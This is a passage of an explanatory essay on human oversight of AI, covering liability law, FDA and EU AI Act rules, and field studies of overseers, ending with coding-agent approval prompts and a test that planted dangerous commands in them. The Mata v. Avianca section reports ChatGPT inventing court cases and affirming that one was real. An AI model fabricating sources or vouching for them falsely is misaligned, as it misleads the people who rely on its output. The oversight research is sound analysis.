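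Patients still have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The 1998 Restatement also has a much more lenient design test for prescription drugs and devices. Under that test, a product has a defective design only if no reasonable clinician who knew its risks and benefits would use it for any class of patients. Several courts have rejected the test, but where it applies, even a poor display would be hard to call defective.

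### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates product liability for software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December", but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still uses the original. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

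Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A warning is therefore evidence about safety but not a complete defence, and the preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

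The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them once she shows that they are likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions. These rules come close to Berz's principle, but they place the burden on the maker rather than the clinician.

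How the law treats fault matters even more for overseers. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party was. If defective software and a radiologist's mistake both contribute to a missed bleed, the radiologist is a third party, so the software's maker owes the patient full compensation. National law may then allow the maker to recover part of the money from the radiologist or her hospital. A driver injured by her own car's defective software has less protection, because her inattention can reduce her claim.

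Under the European Union's directive, a maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but developers don't have to pay for every error. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, and a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. The directive also doesn't affect negligence claims against clinicians.

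### The missed bleed, with and without an explanation

Suppose the software outlines a harmless calcification on the radiologist's scan, and she correctly dismisses it. The software has not analysed four of the image slices because the patient moved, and one of those slices shows a faint bleed that half of competent radiologists would miss on a normal reading. In one version of the case, the screen shows only the outline, while in the other it also shows the message "Slices 4 to 7 not analysed: patient movement". Checking those slices again takes 20 seconds, and nearly every competent radiologist who does so finds the bleed. She doesn't check them again in either version.

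| | Outline only | Outline and note about the slices |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the radiologist | Weak, if she read the scan with ordinary care | Strong, because she skipped an easy and obvious check |
| US claim that the maker failed to warn | Turns on whether general warnings to radiologists were adequate | Weak, because she received a specific warning |
| US claim of unsafe design | Stronger, because the note would have been a cheap improvement | Weaker, unless the software should have blocked her signature until she opened the slices |
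| EU claim against the maker | If the software was defective, the maker owes full compensation | A court is less likely to find a defect, but if it does, the maker still owes full compensation |

The note moves liability from the maker towards the radiologist. This is by definition a blame shift, but it is hard to object to, because she had the time, the skill and a specific reason to look. Without the note, she would have a good defence under the same legal rules, and the maker would have a reason to add a note. When explanations work, liability law can reward makers for providing them and users for checking them.

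The critics' case depends on an explanation that looks as useful as the note but isn't. Suppose the screen instead shows a heat map with no colour over the four slices, and nobody tells the radiologist that blank means "not analysed" rather than "normal". After the bleed comes to light, both the patient's expert and the maker can point to the blank area and argue that the radiologist should have asked about it.

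Negligence law offers her some protection because it compares her with competent colleagues, not with someone who already knows the outcome. Her lawyer could show the scan and the map to other radiologists without telling them what happened. If they missed the bleed as often as radiologists who saw no map, that would be good evidence that the map did not help. Experiments on explanations could also provide such evidence, but they would have to resemble the case closely. A judge might still decide under *Bolitho* that ignoring the blank area was illogical, however many radiologists did it.

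### A driver told to supervise

The best-known recent case about a human supervisor began in April 2019, when George McGee was driving with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to Carrier Management (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, and his car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

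In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, as Marquette Law School (2025) reports. Jurors put the compensatory damages at $129 million in total, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up* (2026). Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. Under the European rule on third parties, a maker found liable for a defect would owe the victims all the compensatory damages and would then have to seek the driver's share from him.

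The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot in unsafe conditions and hadn't monitored their attention well enough, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies. Jurors also considered whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. The 33 percent of fault they assigned to Tesla doesn't show how much weight they gave each claim.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that its car was not defective, that it had given extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the crash. It also argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, which is far easier than finding a faint bleed.

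Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the total it owes would fall from about $243 million to $170 million.

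The verdict is some evidence against the idea that the nearest human always absorbs the blame. Jurors knew that McGee had to supervise and still held the maker partly responsible. But most similar suits against Tesla were settled or dismissed before trial, so this verdict shows only that such a result is possible. The case also concerned whether a maker that relies on human supervision must design the product so that people actually supervise, and it did not involve explanations.

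### Lawyers who could have looked it up

Courts have penalized lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases invented by a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said yes. The judge saw nothing wrong with using AI but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

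A lawyer can check whether a court decision exists by searching a legal database, usually in a minute or two, without an explanation from the model or any understanding of how it works. The burden of taking this precaution, B in the negligence formula, is therefore tiny. The chatbot's assurance was worthless as a check, but a database search would have been reliable. The radiologist, however, has no database in which she can look up whether her patient is bleeding.

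The lawyers in *Mata* not only missed the false cases but stood by them after their opponents reported that they couldn't find them, and the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. He said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent them. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations either.

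These fines are professional discipline, not compensation for harm. They support the principle that whoever signs must do the checks that are easy and reliable, which is narrower than the principle that whoever signs is responsible. A hospital that cites the fines as a reason to hold radiologists responsible for every AI error would have to show that radiologists have a comparable check.

### Who pays by contract

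Many of these disputes begin with a contract. An AI vendor's licence may state that clinicians make all final decisions, or include an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's costs if somebody sues. In the opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, the psychiatrist Silvertooth (2026) warns doctors that vendors have already decided what they are responsible for, in agreements that most doctors probably clicked through.

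Such terms can affect patients who never agreed to them. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful-death case about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The European directive would not let a maker use a licence to limit what it owes an injured patient, but a vendor and a hospital could still agree which of them ultimately pays.

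NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate developer insurance, information for monitoring the tool, and freedom from the disclaimers in its terms of use. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist broad indemnities. Individual radiologists usually don't take part in these negotiations.

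Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says hospitals and the leading AI laboratories are now in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). In most American states, he says, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with a tool they use. Hospitals are especially worried about agents that act outside their protected systems or make decisions that clinicians can't explain.

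The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of this liability away from doctors. In late October 2026 it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the risk is beyond their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

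In November, the association went further and called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be liable for the harm its errors cause. In one of the association's examples, reported by Bettelheim, an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician can't verify what information it used.

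That example supports a shield because the physician could not have caught the error, but the proposal is harder to defend when she could have. The AMA has also called for explanations that physicians can interpret and act on, and a physician who has one and ignores it deserves less protection. Much would depend on the meaning of "as intended". If a product's instructions require her to check every output, a vendor could argue that any doctor who missed an error had not used it as intended, which would leave her with no protection in practice.

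Developers have reasonable objections to being held liable for every error. They don't examine the patient, and they can't control whether a hospital uses the software on the wrong kind of scan or buries its alerts among others. NSO's list of possible errors includes rejecting a correct output, which a developer has a limited ability to prevent. If developers had to insure against every such mistake, they would charge more or keep useful tools off the market. A rule that never held clinicians liable would also weaken their incentive to check the software's output.

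Still, some developers are accepting part of the risk. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that liability will be shared, particularly for systems that act with less human supervision.

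## Regulations that require explanations for overseers

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, but regulators can set conditions that an AI system must meet before anyone uses it. Some of these conditions concern what the overseer will see. In American medicine, whether a regulator examines the software at all can depend on the explanation it provides.

### Software that needs no approval if clinicians can check it

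The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises clinicians. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
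2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that outlines bleeds on head scans fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however good its explanations are. For other software, the fourth criterion can be decisive. In its current guidance, the FDA (2026) describes a program that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies behind the program. But the developer hasn't made clear what information the program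 uses, how it separated the training data from the test data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The program fails only the fourth criterion, so the FDA treats it as a device.

If the developer disclosed all this, the program would no longer count as a device, even though its error rate would be unchanged. The FDA would not review it before sale, and clinicians would have to judge it themselves. If 3,000 clinicians each spent 20 minutes on the validation studies, the total would be 1,000 hours. The FDA's reviewers could have made that assessment once, with the power to demand missing data.

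The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the program's inputs, how the developer built and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. Such a warning could be as useful as the note about unanalysed slices in the invented case of the missed bleed.

But under the law, software qualifies based on what it is meant to make possible, and the FDA writes only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A developer can therefore qualify without showing that clinicians catch more errors when they have the information. For some software that marks suspicious areas on images, however, the FDA has asked developers for studies of how well clinicians read images with and without it.

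The exemption makes most sense when a clinician can check the advice itself. One of the FDA's examples is a program that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The doctor can confirm the warning by looking at the laboratory result. Another example is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The doctor can check the blood pressure reading but not the prediction. Under Fok and Weld's account of verifiability, an explanation should help the doctor much less with the second program than with the first.

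### What changed in 2026

The FDA loosened its reading of the criteria in January 2026.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
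| Advice for urgent decisions | A device | Still a device |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, as detailed as the user needs |

In 2022 the FDA warned that clinicians who get a single answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information. It called this over-reliance on automated suggestions automation bias. The new guidance still discusses automation bias but no longer includes the warning about single answers. The fourth criterion now matters more, since a clinician may receive one answer and the reasons for it instead of a list to choose from. Bansal and colleagues found that such reasons can mislead people when the AI is wrong.

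In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the FDA has only chosen not to regulate software with a single output, without saying that it meets the criteria, and can reverse that choice. The two lawyers welcome the lighter disclosure rules, because the old ones seemed "virtually impossible to meet" without revealing trade secrets. They also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since nobody may have properly validated a risk score that reaches clinicians without review.

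Other critics thought the FDA had been too strict in 2022. According to the law firm Covington (2026), they included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee and argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That criticism of the citation is fair, but there is better evidence for the concern, such as the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a biased model.

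The FDA recognises that a clinician may have no time to use an explanation, so it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption. But it judges urgency by the software's intended use, not by how many staff a hospital employs. The pharmacist who has 20 seconds for each order could be using software designed for an unhurried decision. The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading users with information, which is a reason not to show her scrolling text.

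In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper proposes to classify risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this framework in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Independence and potential harm alone would not show whether clinicians can spot a device's errors. Groups representing health care providers argue that makers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

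### A label that few clinicians opened

Clinicians also encounter predictive tools in electronic health records, such as scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A separate federal rule adopted in 2024 required the makers of certified record software to disclose information about these tools. Certified products support care at more than 96 percent of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

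There were 31 such facts, according to the medical blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). They included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) describes the aim as helping users decide "on their own" whether a tool was fair and otherwise fit for use. The rule did not require anyone to test whether users could do that.

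The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the rule, repealed it in October 2026. This also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so both duties formally remain in force until then.

ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients. When it first proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Critics of explanations want regulators to ask for evidence of usefulness, but the same standard would also require evidence that clinicians can oversee the tools without the information.

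Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some argued the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy the tools and monitor their safety. Such a team can reject a tool that its developer never tested on patients like the hospital's own, but a clinician on a night shift can't, and may not have time to read 31 facts about a score. The post advises hospitals to demand the facts in their contracts, which large hospitals will probably find easier than small ones.

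A link to information about a risk score can count against a clinician even if nobody opens it. Suppose the information included the score's poor performance for patients on dialysis. If she relied on the score for such a patient, a lawyer could ask why she never opened the link. The repeal takes away that argument, but also her chance to learn about the problem from the link.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. This reply is slightly overstated, because a tool that relies on the FDA's exemption must still let clinicians review the basis for its advice. However, the exemption involves no routine check that the developer has met this requirement.

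### The European duties, and when they begin

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Four of its articles matter most for overseers of high-risk systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | A system whose outputs deployers can interpret, with instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain outputs | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
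| 14 | Developer | A system that overseers can understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop, while staying aware of automation bias | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation, on request, for a person whom a decision seriously affects | Open to argument before 2 December 2027 |

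The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them, taking effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply first to stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit, and later to systems built into products, which generally include medical devices. As of December 2026, no developer or deployer has to comply with Articles 13, 14 or 26.

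It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter, which started to apply in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the provisions that define the legal framework for those, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A rejected job applicant who demanded an explanation today would probably have to argue about whether the right exists yet. Once the right clearly exists, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not cover medical devices as such, so the patient with the missed bleed could not use it.

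Article 14 comes closer than the American rules to requiring a usable explanation. It requires a system that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to detect malfunctions and interpret outputs correctly. But some of its requirements would be easy to meet formally without helping the overseer. A developer could try to meet the one about automation bias with a warning in the manual, although general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in experiments.

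Article 26 covers needs that an explanation can't meet, such as training and authority. An employer can't comply by assigning oversight to a junior recruiter who lacks the authority to overrule the ranking. The article does not mention time, which the pharmacist needs most. A court could read "support" to include time, but a hospital that expects the pharmacist to handle 180 orders an hour could argue that it has provided training, authority and a working reject button.

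Technical standards that are still being written will largely determine whether anyone has to prove that overseers can do the job. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and the law will presume that they comply if they follow the official standards. The EU postponed the duties partly so that these standards would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 14 could be demanding if the standards require a trial with real users, but the invented explanation A could pass if they require only documents.

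### When a human decision counts as human

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies can make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and in most cases must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

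A company can avoid Article 22 by having a human decide, but European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculated scores, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score,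 because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The court considered how the score is used, not only whether a person signs the letter. That makes it harder to use human review as a formality. But a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that the review is a formality. Suppose a bank employee reviews 1,000 applicants with poor scores and refuses 990. She may be copying the score, or the score may be right about nearly all of them. It would be more informative to check whether the ten she approved repaid their loans more often than other applicants with similar scores. This would test her discrimination, in the sense used for overseers.

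An explanation could help the bank whether or not the employee uses it. If she uses it to find applicants whom the score has misjudged, she is making the decision. If she doesn't, the bank can still cite the explanation as evidence that she could have found them.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of her credit score. It held that a complex formula would not be enough, because she must be able to understand which of her data were used and how. No equally clear ruling requires that the employee who has to check such a system can understand its explanation.

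### What the human is there to do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a human to a system without deciding what that person is for. They identify nine roles. The person may correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or be answerable for the result. The person may also serve as a sign that somebody has taken care, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people deal with the system.

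These roles call for different information. To correct errors, a loan officer needs something she can check against the applicant's file. To give reasons, she needs an explanation the applicant can follow. She can be held answerable with little more than her name on the form. If her job is to slow the process down, an explanation that lets her approve loans faster works against it. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to state which role they intend and then regulate the human and the machine as one system. In their terms, critics of explanations fear that overseers who are supposed to correct errors under the law will only be answerable for them.

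Ben Green (2022) makes that case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some tried to make oversight meaningful, for example by requiring that officials understand the outputs. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that explanations don't reliably fix this and may lead people to trust an algorithm more.

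He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. He also concludes that the policies shift accountability from the agencies and vendors who chose and built the algorithm to the officials who use it.

The first consequence is hard to prove, since nobody knows which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised oversight. The FDA's exemption is the clearest example of the mechanism, although Green wrote about government decisions. Congress exempted a class of software from review because a clinician can check it. The second consequence is plausible, but the experiments on blame have mostly not tested it.

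Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to publish its case and get democratic approval. It could not use oversight to justify the algorithm without showing that the oversight works.

Such evidence need not be expensive if the explanation is good. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors that overseers let through, from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a trial needs roughly

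n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

wrong outputs in each group. The invented explanation B cut that share from 60 to 30 percent, and about 40 wrong outputs per group would be enough to detect it. A fall from 60 to 50 percent would take about 385. These are minimums if each person judges several outputs. If the system errs once in a hundred cases, 385 natural errors would take 38,500 cases per group, so testers would have to plant errors, which could make overseers unusually alert.

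### The case for requiring information

Even people who doubt that explanations help have reasons to keep rules like these. A loan officer who sees only a score cannot tell that it is based on somebody else's debt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people judge an AI's answers. A rule that requires such information at least gives overseers a right to it, which they would otherwise have only if their employer negotiated for it. Many of the failures in experiments were also due to particular formats of explanation, and a rule can require better ones.

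Information can help people other than the overseer at the screen, such as the hospital teams who used the model cards or a regulator investigating a pattern of errors. An overseer's success also depends on her workload and on how her employer treats her objections, which a rule about explanations does not address.

Under the AI Act, developers cannot substitute an explanation for a safe system. Article 9 requires them to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and also provide information and training. Other articles set requirements for data quality and accuracy. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act imposes no comparable duties on an employee who oversees the system, though a doctor who runs her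 own practice may count as the system's deployer. Separately, the Product Liability Directive can make the developer pay for harm caused by a defect.

Green's objection therefore applies less strongly to the AI Act than to the American exemption. The Act requires explanations for overseers in addition to the developer's other duties, whereas the exemption accepts them in place of a review by the FDA, so a clinician who can't use the explanation may be the only person checking the software. The FDA could reduce that risk without a new law by recommending usability tests for every product that relies on the exemption, not just some.

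## Overseers observed at work

Few developers are required to test whether overseers can use the information they are shown, so most evidence about real oversight comes from employers' records and researchers who watched people work. The most commonly reported figure is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject.

### What an override rate can show

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *D* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects and *f* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

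override rate = e × D + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose two overseers each reject 30 outputs in 1,000. The first overseer's system makes 30 errors, and she catches them all. The second overseer's system makes 200 errors, but she rejects outputs at random, so she catches about 6 errors and throws out about 24 good outputs. Both have an override rate of 3 percent. A high rate is also inconclusive, because an overseer can reject outputs out of habit.

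Time per case can show that an overseer hasn't read a file, for example when they spend only two seconds on it, but even ten minutes doesn't prove that they have.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

Some of the best evidence that overseers can resist a system's errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The fault corrupted some inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

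The system marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They still investigated only 66 percent of the marked calls, and 57 percent of those the system had marked by mistake because of the fault.

They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

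The workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. Anyone who relied on those sources would have tended to agree with the correct score, even without noticing that the tool's score was wrong. But the workers weren't ignoring the tool. Among calls that met the threshold for mandatory investigation when correctly scored, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived.

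The result for mistaken flags is less impressive than it looks. The gap between 66 and 57 percent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, though the true value is somewhat higher because the 66 percent includes the mistaken flags. Many of the errors were small, and a family that scored 18 but should have scored 17 may well have needed a visit.

Workers saw no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. The researchers suspect that access to those records, time to read them and experience of deciding without a score helped the workers. Workers hired after the score was introduced lack that experience and may find it harder to disagree with the score.

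### Radiologists and unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. Over ten months, the researchers observed them for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 cases. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs and came without an explanation.

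Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer used the AI's results regularly. When the AI circled a spot they had not marked, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared earlier scans. One radiologist examined three such spots, dismissed one and added the other two to his findings.

Breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, on average. They glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed most of them because they had learned from years of use that it often marked harmless tissue. The radiologists who estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays also rarely changed their minds. The AI might answer "11 years 8 months", but their textbook had only one reference image per year of age, so all they could do was look at the same X-ray again.

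Fok and Weld's account of verifiability fits the lung and bone-age results. A radiologist can examine what is circled on a lung scan from several angles, but an age in years and months gives her nothing to examine. The account fits the breast results less well, because that AI also marked specific spots. Lack of time and too many useless marks seem to have mattered more there.

An explanation might have helped the radiologists who used AI to assess bone age. They wondered whether the AI based its results on the wrist or the fingers, because they considered the fingers more reliable. The developers could have provided maps showing which areas most affected each result, but the hospital's version of the tool had none. Lebovitz and colleagues want AI tools to explain more, but they warn that an explanation doesn't give a doctor the time or the willingness to use it.

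Responsibility may have made these radiologists more careful. One who specialised in chest scans said radiologists still look closely at each case because "you're still responsible". But the study can't show whether the doctors who ignored the AI missed any cancers, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients.

### Signing what the computer decided

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how the system turned 24 facts about a person into a score. The system put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. People in the third were shut out of most programmes and had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska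 and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

The government intended the score as advice and left the final decision to the clerk, but many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person wanted. HIIG does not report how often clerks changed a profile, and such a count would be hard to interpret because a clerk who changes a profile to please a client may be correcting an unfair profile or just avoiding an argument.

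Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months through a system called PXDX. Cigna's records showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total, compared with the 10,000 hours it would have taken at two minutes per claim.

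PXDX compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch, which did not require sophisticated AI. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

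A rule this simple can be explained in full by saying that the test is not on the list for this diagnosis. A doctor could understand that in a few seconds, but would have to read the patient's file to know whether the patient needed the test. Cigna refused to cover one patient's $350 blood test, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

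The reports don't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, but patients may pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing even when a denial is wrong. With so few appeals, the doctors who signed the denials would seldom learn of a mistake.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have turned many ordinary users into overseers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, as the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Anthropic changed that default this year.

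At that moment the user sees the command and can approve it, refuse it or tell the agent not to ask again. The command may not contain what she needs to judge it. For example, `git reset --hard` throws away any changes she hasn't saved to the project's history, but it doesn't show whether there are any. A command that uploads code can look harmless if she doesn't know that the destination is public. The company now gives both facts to an automated checker.

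Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As the company acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe what the agent will do for the user, but users also reject some plans simply as a matter of taste.

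Anthropic had a research firm test whether people were paying attention. The firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who approve quickly may also get through more requests.

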